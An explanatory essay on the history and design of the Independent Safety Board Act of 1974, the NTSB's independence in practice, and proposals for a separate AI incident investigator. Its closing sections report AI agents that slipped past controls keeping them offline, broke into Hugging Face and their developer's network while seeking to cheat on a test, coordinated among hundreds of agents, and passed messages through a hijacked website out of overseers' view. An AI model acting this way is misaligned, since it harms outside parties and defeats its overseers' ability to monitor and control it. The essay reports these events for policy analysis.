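# The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 and Proposals for a Separate AI Incident Investigator

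## Why Congress separated crash investigators from the Transportation Department, and what the Act provides

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the U.S. Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency. The NTSB investigates aviation, rail, highway, marine and pipeline accidents. It determines the *probable cause* of an accident, a formal finding that assigns no legal blame, and publishes *safety recommendations*, which nobody has to adopt. Binding rules come from regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Department of Transportation that certifies aircraft and pilots and runs air traffic control. Several proposals for investigating accidents caused by artificial intelligence are modeled on the NTSB, and their supporters have to decide whether the investigator should be separate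 from the regulator.

Congress separated crash investigators from the Transportation Department because of a conflict of interest. An aircraft can crash because a pilot made a mistake or a part broke, but also because the FAA approved a poor design or tolerated a fault it knew about, or because an FAA controller sent two aircraft to the same place. If the FAA investigates, or if the investigator answers to the same cabinet secretary as the FAA, officials end up judging their own work or that of close colleagues. Even without lying, an investigator worried about their career may stop once the pilot's error is plain, before reaching the regulator's. The department also has aims other than safety. The U.S. Congress' *Conference report on DOT Act of 1966* (1966), which contains the department's founding text, lists safety alongside speed, efficiency and convenience.

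### From the Commerce Department to the NTSB

The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* begins with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which told the Department of Commerce to investigate the causes of aircraft accidents and also to regulate and promote aviation. At first the department kept its findings on individual crashes confidential and published little beyond statistics, partly because it feared the reports would be used in court. This secrecy became hard to maintain after March 1931, when an airliner crash in Kansas killed Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's football coach, and the public demanded an explanation. In 1934 Congress gave the department the power to summon witnesses and hold public hearings, required it to publish the causes of serious accidents, and barred the use of its reports in damages suits. The 1974 Act likewise requires investigators to publish their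 findings and keeps their reports out of damages suits.

Publicity did not remove the conflict of interest. In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Commerce Department, which operated the radio beacons that airline pilots navigated by, found fault with the airline, while a Senate committee that also investigated the crash found fault with the department.

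Congress responded in 1938 with the Air Safety Board, whose three members could investigate crashes and make recommendations but could not write rules. The board was part of the new aviation regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, but worked independently. After less than two years, President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it in a 1940 reorganisation and gave its duties to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air fares and routes and also wrote the safety rules until 1958.

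In 1958 Congress moved responsibility for safety rules to a new agency, the forerunner of today's FAA, but did not move crash investigation. The investigator and the safety regulator therefore belonged to different organisations for about eight years. The Department of Transportation Act of 1966 ended this separation by placing both the FAA and the NTSB in the new department. The NTSB took over crash investigations and started work in 1967.

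The main account of Congress's thinking in 1966 is the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report that argued for separation. According to the committee, Congress knew that the FAA's rules or its air traffic control could contribute to crashes, and it wanted a board that would feel free to criticise them. It put the board in the Transportation Department only for administrative support, because a board with fewer than 300 staff seemed too small to need its own personnel and budget services.

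### What went wrong between 1967 and 1974

In October 1970, the NTSB was about to publish a report that held the FAA partly responsible for a 1969 midair collision that had killed more than 80 people. The FAA's two most senior officials asked to meet the board. They pressed it to rewrite the report and to let the FAA revise accident reports before publication. The board refused. The Senate Committee on Commerce was troubled that the officials had thought their request reasonable because the two bodies shared a building and appeared on the same organisation chart. The board's chairman, John Reed, had promised the committee in 1971 to report any interference at once, but he did not tell it about the meeting. He explained in 1973 that he had not thought it serious.

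Most of the committee's other evidence concerns staffing. The committee said White House aides pressed Reed to dismiss the board's executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat whose work Reed praised, because they wanted the post for a former aide to a Republican senator. The former Senate aide arrived as a consultant in January 1971, and letters soon went out over his name with the title "Executive Director" while the civil servant still held the post. After the civil servant gave up and left, the former Senate aide became "General Manager", with a nearly identical job description. He had no background in aviation safety. He told the crash investigators that the White House had sent him to "straighten the Board out", and he tried unsuccessfully to change the definition of probable cause. The committee also said the board hired a political friend of the administration, who had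 no experience in the field either, as a consultant at $100 a day on the transportation secretary's recommendation.

In its annual report for 1971, the board said that the public took it for a subordinate part of the department, that this appearance was "nearly as detrimental as would be actual infringement", and that it wanted an organisational remedy. In March 1973, as the members considered repeating the statement, an assistant secretary of transportation warned Reed that the administration could discipline Republican members who supported it, and Reed passed the message on.

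The committee asked the five members what had happened and printed their letters, which differ somewhat. Reed confirmed the threat, but wrote that the same official had later told him to ignore it and that it concerned only the board's place in the department. William Haley remembered a broader message that included a warning not to criticize the FAA publicly. Louis Thayer, an independent, remembered roughly the same. Isabel Burgess recalled Reed saying that the secretary "was furious", but did not recall any talk of discipline. Francis McAdams had heard about it from someone else. Reed, Haley, Burgess and McAdams all wrote, in varying terms, that they knew of no departmental pressure on the board's accident reports, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's visit in 1970.

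The committee's account rests on testimony that officials gave under oath at hearings in 1973, but the printed report is the majority's summary of that testimony, and on the staffing affair it often states only what "appears" to have happened. Two Republican senators, Norris Cotton and Glenn Beall, refused to endorse that part. They agreed that the board should be independent and did not dispute the events, but they objected that a committee report passed judgement on recognisable people who had no chance to answer in it, when the hearing record was enough on its own.

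There is good evidence that the administration meddled in hiring and tried to control what the board published about its own status, but none that anyone changed a finding about a crash. The one documented attempt to do so failed. The president's budget office made a similar assessment in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223 Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975), the file of advice to President Gerald Ford on whether to sign. The office wrote that many people saw the NTSB as part of the department, although no one seemed to doubt its independence in investigations. The Senate committee drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. It held that appearing independent matters as much as being independent, because people who think the investigator belongs to the department will not believe a report that clears the department.

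### The DC-10 cargo door

The best-known failure of American air safety regulation in those years involved the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. On June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. The door had looked shut, but its latches had not fully closed. When it blew out, the hold lost pressure at once, and the higher pressure in the cabin buckled the floor above the hold, damaging the control cables that ran through it to the tail. The crew landed safely. Within a month, the NTSB recommended a lock whose handle could not close unless the locking pins had engaged, and vents to equalise the pressure above and below the floor.

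The FAA's regional staff had begun to prepare an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct a type of aircraft. The FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, instead accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to fix the door through service bulletins, which were not binding. The arrangement soon became notorious as the "gentlemen's agreement". On March 3, 1974, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew out minutes after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The manufacturer's records listed a modification to that door that nobody had carried out.

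The written case for the Act gives little support to the idea that Congress was responding to the DC-10 crash near Paris. The Senate Committee on Commerce's argument for separation runs to about sixteen pages, including letters, and never mentions the DC-10. Neither do the findings in the statute. The plan was also older than the crash. The catalogue entry for the published hearings, the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Independent safety board act of 1974* (1975), gives their dates as September 12, 1973 and April 9 and 10, 1974. The April sessions took place five weeks after the crash, so the senators almost certainly knew about it, and it may well have helped the bill pass.

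The DC-10 case is weak support for separation. The NTSB was still inside the Transportation Department in 1972, yet it found the defect and published the right remedy. The failure came afterwards, when the FAA settled for less than the board had recommended. If any part of the Act addresses that failure, it is the duty to reply publicly to recommendations.

### How the bill changed on its way through Congress

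The Senate proposed separating the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Transportation Department. The House bill, H.R. 15223, dealt only with rail safety and hazardous materials when a House committee approved it in June 1974. The Senate committee wrote its own bill, S. 4057, with a third title on the NTSB. In October the Senate replaced the House's text with a version of S. 4057, which negotiators from the two chambers then cut back.

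The executive branch was more concerned about the board's powers than about whether it stayed in the department. Claude Brinegar, the secretary of transportation, wrote to the Senate in September 1974 that he did not object to the board's leaving but strongly opposed giving it more authority. According to the budget office's memo in the White House file, however, both that office and the department had told Congress that they would prefer to keep the board where it was. The NTSB had opposed an earlier bill, S. 2401, which would have set up a new safety agency under a single administrator, but it recommended that Ford sign the final bill.

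Ford signed on January 3, 1975, and the board became a separate agency on April 1. Its charter is Title III of the U.S. Congress' *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975); the amended provisions now stand at sections 1101 to 1155 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Because the Senate report describes S. 4057, it is an unreliable guide to what became law. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Senate bill S. 4057 | Act as signed |
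|---|---|---|
| Department's reply to a recommendation | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Members with a technical safety background | All five | At least two |
| Chairman's term | As long as the member serves on the board | Two years |
| Right to intervene in other agencies' rulemaking | Yes | No |
| Authorised funds | $14 million, $16 million and $18 million over three years | $12 million a year for two years |

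### What the Act provides

Title III begins with Congress's finding that an investigator can do the NTSB's work properly only if it is "totally separate and independent" from every other part of the federal government. Congress reasoned that the NTSB has to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulate and review those agencies' rules and practices, and that its conclusions may be unfavorable to those agencies or the people who run them. The finding is broader than the case before the committee required, because it rules out placing the investigator in any department, even one with no role in transport.

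The president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. Members whose terms expire stay until a successor takes over, which prevents some vacancies but also lets the president keep a member in place by delaying a replacement. Three members make a quorum. The president may remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a protection that later dismissals have tested. The chairman runs the staff and the budget but must follow policies that the whole board sets. The Senate bill would have given the chairman a five-year term. The budget office objected that an outgoing president could leave the next president with a chairman who did not share the new president's outlook, and the negotiators settled on a two-year term.

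Much of this predated the Act. The five-member structure dates from 1966, and Senator Vance Hartke told the Senate that the negotiators left it largely unchanged because it had worked well enough. The rule on expertise requires little. In June 1976, at a hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Nominations* (1976), senators considered Kay Bailey, a Texas lawyer and state legislator with no experience in aviation. Senator John Tower presented her inexperience as an advantage. Three of the five members already came from aviation, and the board spent 85 percent of its staff and money on it, although 93 percent of fatal transport accidents happened on the roads.

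When the NTSB sends a budget request, legislative proposal or draft testimony to the president or the budget office, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. No official may require the board to submit these documents for approval first. An administration therefore cannot reduce the board's budget request without Congress knowing the original amount.

This clause drew the strongest resistance of any in the title. The budget office considered advising a veto over it, and in the signing statement in the White House file, Ford calls it "unacceptable" and promises to ask Congress to change it. Negotiators had already softened the clause. An earlier version also barred officials from *requesting* an advance look, while the final text bars them only from requiring one. This reassured the Department of Transportation's lawyers, who wrote that the administration was not "totally lacking in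 a review mechanism" because it could still ask for a look and the president appointed the members.

The Act requires the board to determine the cause or probable cause of civil aircraft accidents, of railroad accidents that kill someone, do substantial damage or involve a passenger train, and of pipeline accidents that kill someone or do substantial damage. The Act also covers major marine accidents, under rules agreed with the Coast Guard, and highway accidents that the board selects in cooperation with the states. The board may investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem.

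The board's investigators may enter the site of an accident, examine wreckage, and inspect relevant records and facilities. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, order autopsies, and demand written answers from companies and government agencies. A federal court can order compliance and punish anyone who defies the order. With so few staff, the board may also ask the secretary of transportation to gather the facts of an accident and then determine the cause itself. The department may not do this fact-finding if someone alleges wrongdoing or neglect by the federal government. This exception is perhaps the statute's clearest recognition of the conflict of interest that led Congress to separate the board from the department, though it applies only when someone makes such an allegation.

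When the NTSB sends the secretary of transportation a safety recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to answer in writing. The secretary may agree to adopt all, part or none of it, but must give a timetable for any part accepted and detailed reasons for any part refused. The board must announce both the recommendation and the reply in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and make copies available. An informal understanding like the one over the DC-10 door would still be lawful under this section, but the department would have to give its reasons in writing. The 1974 text doesn't require airlines or manufacturers to answer the board's recommendations.

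The Act also requires the board to assess how well other agencies prevent accidents and to publish its findings, so the board can criticize an agency without waiting for a crash.

No part of a board report on an accident may serve as evidence in a suit for damages arising from it. The Senate Committee on Commerce wanted to keep the board out of such litigation. The rule should also make witnesses and companies somewhat more willing to talk, but the board must publish its reports, so a claimant's lawyer can still read them and look for other proof of the same facts. In December 1974, the Navy objected that people who expect a lawsuit will treat the investigation as a contest anyway. It wanted the board either to wait until the courts had finished or to adopt courtroom safeguards. Congress required neither. Waiting would have left a dangerous defect in service until the litigation ended.

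Some of the board's current rules were added after 1974. Title 49 of the U.S. Code now explicitly includes accidents involving government aircraft, other than those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, among the accidents the board investigates. The 1974 text does not name them. Another section lets members confer in private if they take no vote, the general counsel and at least one member from each political party attend, and the board publishes a summary within two business days.

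### What the Act withholds

The NTSB cannot make safety rules. It can make binding rules only about its own procedure and the reporting of accidents to it. It cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or order a recall. It hears appeals from pilots and others whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked, a judicial task it took over along with crash investigation, but it cannot start such a case. The reasoning behind separation also supports keeping the board from writing safety rules, because if it wrote them, the next crash might be the board's fault and it would have to investigate itself.

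The Senate bill, S. 4057, went further and would have given the NTSB the right to take part in other agencies' rulemaking proceedings as an advocate for safety. The Senate Committee on Commerce argued that often the only participants in these proceedings were companies with money at stake, and that the board would speak for safety without gaining any power to decide. The department and the budget office objected, and the negotiators removed the section. The board could still make recommendations, but the FAA decided whether to adopt them.

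## How well the board's independence has worked

Leaving the Transportation Department freed the NTSB from the department's control, and the board criticises the FAA freely. But it depends on others to act on its recommendations, and it sometimes waits decades for the changes it wants. It also still relies for technical help on the manufacturers and airlines it investigates. The president appoints the board's members, and in October 2026 a federal court ruled that the president may also dismiss them at will.

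### The 2025 collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest American air disaster since 2001. The FAA had drawn the helicopter route and ran the control tower, so this was the kind of crash Congress had wanted a separate investigator to handle.

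The investigators finished in just under a year. They recovered the wreckage from the Potomac River, held a three-day hearing with 33 hours of testimony, and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. Within six weeks they found that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below a jet approaching one of the runways. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The board issued urgent recommendations that March, and according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the secretary of transportation acted on them immediately.

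The helicopter's crew were flying higher than the route allowed, but the board looked for causes beyond their error. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), argued in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* that human error is a consequence of failures elsewhere in a system, so an investigator who finds an error has to ask what allowed it to kill people. At the January 27, 2026, meeting where she spoke, the board adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It traced the collision to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airliners. The FAA had also failed to review its own data or to act on recommendations to move the helicopters away. The board faulted the Army's safety oversight as well.

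Few official reports criticize a regulator this bluntly. This doesn't prove that separation made such criticism possible, because the board had also blamed the FAA in 1970, when it was still part of the Department of Transportation and under pressure not to.

In September 2026 the board rated 11 of 33 FAA replies to its safety recommendations "unacceptable" (David Shepardson, Reuters, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The board uses this rating when the recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long. The FAA responded that it had ordered controllers to keep helicopters and airplanes apart, had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing them in six major ones. The other 22 replies were not rated unacceptable, but the FAA has not necessarily done everything they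 cover.

### Cockpit traffic alerts and the rival bills

The best-known disputed recommendation concerns Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, while ADS-B In receives those broadcasts from other aircraft and can show nearby traffic on a cockpit display and sound an alert. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since January 2020 but does not require ADS-B In.

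In a simulation of the Washington collision, the NTSB found that ADS-B In would have given the jet's crew a spoken alert with the helicopter's direction and distance 59 seconds before impact, and a second alert at 35 seconds. The helicopter's crew would have had 48 seconds of warning. The older warning system on the jet gave its pilots about 20 seconds.

The board asked for a collision avoidance system in all civil aircraft in 1969, long before the technology existed, after a midair collision in Indiana killed 83 people. The FAA has reasons to move more slowly than the board would like, because it has to weigh the cost of fitting equipment to thousands of aircraft, while the board may recommend whatever it thinks would prevent the next crash. A refusal is therefore not always a failure. In this case, the FAA did not refuse outright. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters in July 2026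 that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. In September, the board complained that the FAA still had not said whether it would write a rule.

Congress considered two competing bills. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which included an ADS-B In requirement, in December 2025. In the House, the bill needed a two-thirds majority under fast-track rules and fell one vote short. House committee leaders had a broader bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026, all four serving board members wrote to those leaders that they could not support the ALERT Act, partly because it did not require ADS-B In wherever the FAA requires ADS-B Out. The committees rewrote the bill with the board's help. In its March Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board (2026), the board said the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies had carried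 it out. The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10.

The two chambers then failed to agree on a single text before their August recess (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). In November the senators leading the negotiations, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, announced a deal covering civilian aircraft, but the military provisions remained open (Associated Press, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). On December 7 the four committees involved reached a final agreement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). It would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026) and would cover military aircraft, with an exception for high-security missions. Congress had yet to vote on it when ABC News published *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*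 (2026).

If the bill passes, the board will get most of what it wanted on this point, but the deadline is 2031, 62 years after the first request. It will also have taken a disaster within sight of the Capitol and a campaign by the victims' families. The board's independence helped in one respect, by letting it publicly tell the chairmen of two House committees that their bill was inadequate, after which they changed it.

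### What the acceptance rate measures

The board has often said that recipients accept more than 80 percent of its recommendations. It had issued 15,682 recommendations by September 2025, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The acceptance rate is usually a share of closed recommendations. The board closes a recommendation when the recipient has acted or has plainly decided not to, and marks the outcome acceptable or unacceptable.

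The rate is therefore a poor measure of speed, since a recommendation that a railroad adopts after thirty-five years counts the same as one it adopts in a week, and one that is still open may not count at all. Homendy gave examples in a June 2026 speech to the Royal Aeronautical Society's Washington branch. The board first asked railroads in 1969 for a system that stops a train automatically before a collision. In 2005 a freight train in South Carolina ran through a switch set the wrong way, hit a parked train and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. Congress did not require the system until 2008, after another collision. The board had also been warning for thirty years that ruptured pipelines were shut off too slowly when a gasoline pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999 and killed three young people.

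The rate also gives a change to a training manual the same weight as a new fleet-wide rule. The board itself decides what counts as acceptable. It also chooses what to ask for, so it could raise the rate by asking for less, though there is little sign of that in the ADS-B case.

In other ways, the rate understates the board's influence. After an Amtrak train hit a truck at a badly designed crossing in Missouri in 2022, Homendy announced that she would not leave until there was a plan to fix it. The state closed the crossing and spent $50 million on 49 others along the same line. The board never issued a recommendation, so the rate does not reflect these changes.

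The 80 percent can't fairly be compared with the 22 out of 33 FAA replies that the board did not reject after the Washington collision. The September ratings are early judgements on a single case, while most of the long-run figure comes from closed recommendations.

Neither the rate nor the steep fall in airline deaths since the 1970s shows by itself that separation worked. Over the same decades, aircraft became more reliable, simulators improved pilot training, and new instruments warned crews of high ground and other traffic. Airline travel also became much safer in countries that organised their investigators differently. In Britain, for instance, air accident investigators still belong to the Department for Transport, although the aviation regulator does not. Crediting separation would require knowing how often the FAA would have acted on the same recommendations from a board inside the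 US Department of Transportation. The DC-10 case showed that the board could already find the right remedy before 1975. The Act's duty to reply publicly has plausibly helped, but Congress could have imposed it while keeping the board inside the department.

### The party system

The board opens more than 1,300 domestic cases a year with a little over 400 employees, so it has to rely on outside experts. Under its party system, an NTSB investigator leads the inquiry and invites organisations that know the equipment or the operation, usually the manufacturer, the airline and the unions. The FAA takes part by right. The board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone claiming damages. The parties' specialists examine wreckage and records in groups led by NTSB staff, check the factual reports for errors, and may send the board their own view of the cause. They do not take part in the analysis, and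 only board members vote.

In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the board commissioned, Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at the research institute RAND argued that this arrangement contains a conflict of interest. A finding against a manufacturer can cost it a great deal in lawsuits and lost sales, even though the board's report is not admissible in court. The manufacturer's engineers may therefore steer investigators towards an explanation that suits the company, or pass what they learn to its lawyers, while the victims' families have no representative in the investigation. The RAND team wanted the board to keep the system but rely on it less in complicated cases, and to bring in independent experts from universities and government laboratories. Its argument rested mainly on the parties' incentives rather than on proof that a party had distorted a finding.

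The board defends including manufacturers in its investigations by arguing that nobody knows an aircraft as well as the company that built it, and that a manufacturer inside the investigation can correct a dangerous fault within days. It also points out that the parties watch each other. If a manufacturer tries to blame the pilots, the pilots' union will object. This argument is good when the parties' interests conflict, but much weaker when the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA would all prefer that nobody examine an issue.

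In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing was a party to the investigation. Two months later Homendy told a Senate committee that the company still had not named the workers on the team that handled such panels, and Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards. In June a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The board said that Boeing had broken the agreement it signed as a party. It cut off the company's access to investigative information, barred it from questioning witnesses at the coming hearing and told the Justice Department about the breach. Boeing apologised and formally remained a party.

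The board found in June 2025 that four bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It held the company's manufacturing process responsible rather than the individual workers, and it criticised the FAA's oversight. Boeing's status as a party to the investigation does not seem to have softened the findings. But the case shows how much an investigator depends on a company's cooperation. Boeing said it had no record of the work on the panel, and if none existed, the board could not obtain one by subpoena.

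Industry also supplies some of the board's members. Michael Graham, who joined in 2020, had been a safety director at the aircraft maker Textron Aviation. John DeLeeuw had been a safety executive at American Airlines, whose flight was in the Washington collision. He joined in March 2026, after the board had adopted its report on the collision. People with such backgrounds have the knowledge of the subject that the Act calls for, but they also know the people they are judging.

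### Dismissals, vacancies and staff cuts

On May 5, 2025, three months into the Washington investigation, a White House personnel official dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chairman and a Democrat, by email. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* records that the email gave no grounds, although the Act allows removal only for the causes it lists. Brown sued in June. In December he added a claim of racial discrimination, arguing that the administration had summarily fired Black commissioners across the government. Fortune (2025) reported that the White House called the dismissal lawful and that its lawyers argued the Act's protection against removal was unconstitutional.

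In February 2026, before the court had ruled, the Senate confirmed DeLeeuw to the rest of Brown's term by 50 votes to 45, on party lines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). In March the White House removed a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican. Inman had signed the board's letter against the ALERT Act the month before, but the letter is a poor explanation for his removal because Trump then made Graham, who had also signed it, vice chairman.

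Brown's case came to depend on Trump v. Slaughter, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that Congress cannot protect the commission's members from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Court counted writing binding rules, suing in the government's name and deciding cases within an agency as executive power. It upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve and did not rule on other agencies.

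The NTSB looked like one of the better candidates for an exception. Earlier rulings had left room for expert boards without substantial executive power, and Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued that the NTSB was such a board. The board cannot regulate, but it does decide pilots' licence appeals, which is hard to distinguish from the adjudication that the Court called executive. On October 31, 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich ruled that board members do wield executive power and that the president may remove them at will. She also dismissed the discrimination claim. A higher court could still reverse the trial judge's decision, but Brown's term ends on December 31, 2026, so an appeal could do little to restore him to his seat.

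The rest of the Act's design survives, including Senate confirmation, the limit on members from one party and the three-member quorum. The Congressional Research Service suggests that quorum rules can restrain a president, because the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees until an agency has too few members to act. But these rules are just as useful to a president who wants to stop an investigator's work. By late August 2026 the NTSB had four members, and Graham, whom the Senate had confirmed for a new term in May, announced he would retire on October 2. Ryan (2026) pointed out in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that this would leave three members, exactly a quorum, unless the Senate seated someone else first. With three members, one more dismissal would leave the board unable to exercise its powers.

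The board's staff has also fallen about 7 percent, from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025. The board attributes the decline to retirements, other departures and a government-wide hiring freeze, and expected more people to leave in 2026. The decline does not look like an attempt to deprive the board in particular of resources. Some of its posts were exempt from the freeze, the president's 2027 budget would pay for 445 staff again, and the board adopted 18 percent more investigative reports in 2025 than in 2024.

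There is no evidence that the dismissals, the vacancies or the staff cuts changed a finding. The Washington report is the best test so far. The day after the collision, President Trump suggested that diversity policies at the FAA were to blame. A year later, and eight months after Brown's dismissal, the board blamed the helicopter route and the FAA's neglect of its own data. This was a fairly mild test, because Trump had been in office for only nine days when the aircraft collided and the FAA had made the decisions at issue under earlier administrations. A crash that investigators could trace to a decision by the president's own appointees would be a harder test. Even then, a member who softened a report's wording to keep their job would be unlikely to leave a record of it.

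## Who investigates AI incidents now, and the proposals for a separate body

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for *AI incidents*, in which an AI system causes harm, or for near misses, in which it could have. The company that built the system usually investigates, and it decides how much outsiders may see. This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

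### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test.

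Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on July 16 and, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, suspected an AI agent acting on its own. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it was working with outside forensic specialists and had reported the breach to law enforcement. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19, traced the breach to its own models the next day, and said so publicly on July 21.

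OpenAI had received earlier warnings. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compiles a timeline from the company's own disclosures. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on July 5, OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 alarm did not understand what the agents had been doing, and that it is still reviewing how this happened.

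An NTSB investigator would want to know why the tests continued. So far the public has mostly OpenAI's own account, because the company did not include that question in the outside inquiry it invited.

### What the outside researchers could examine

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives both lengths).

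For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13. Fortune gave a narrower period, July 7 to 13, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read come from July 7 or later.

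The researchers studied the models' behavior and hardly examined OpenAI's conduct. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network, OpenAI's handling of its investigation, or the repairs it planned.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, except a general description of the terms. The researchers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. The company was generous in some ways. After planning for a two-day visit, it invited them back twice, the second time to give them more transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

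The researchers took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They needed AI to get through so much material, but called the AI agents that did much of the analysis "often-unreliable". Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned this could weaken the investigation. A government investigator would have the same difficulty, and would need either its own computing power or a legal right to use the company's.

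METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the researchers knew that their report might make other developers less willing to invite outsiders in. They said in a footnote that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The company under investigation set the terms for the investigators, whereas under the NTSB's party system the board sets the terms for the manufacturer.

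### What Congress asked for

Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on July 31. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking the company for the logs, the detailed records of what the agents did. OpenAI answered on August 31, mainly by pointing to reports that were already public.

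In reply, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. He said OpenAI had not released the logs or disclosed how often its models had reached the internet without permission, how it had rated them under its own safety policy before the test, or whether it had told any government agency about the breach. He also objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, received a similar request about its own security lapses and did not release its logs either, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

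Soon afterwards, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over an abandoned German website and used it for weeks to pass messages to one another. Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, asked OpenAI whether it had given METR and Redwood any data on this and whether it had refused any of their requests. The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He asked 16 questions and wanted answers by October 1 (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

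These letters were requests, which a company can decline. The Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have also opened inquiries, and they can compel evidence. But their job is to decide whether a company broke the law, which is narrower than explaining what went wrong, and they don't have to publish an explanation. In early November, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that almost everything known about the breach still came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the researchers OpenAI had invited.

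### What companies have to report

California and the European Union already have *incident reporting regimes*, rules on which incidents a developer must report, to whom and how fast. Neither regime guaranteed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

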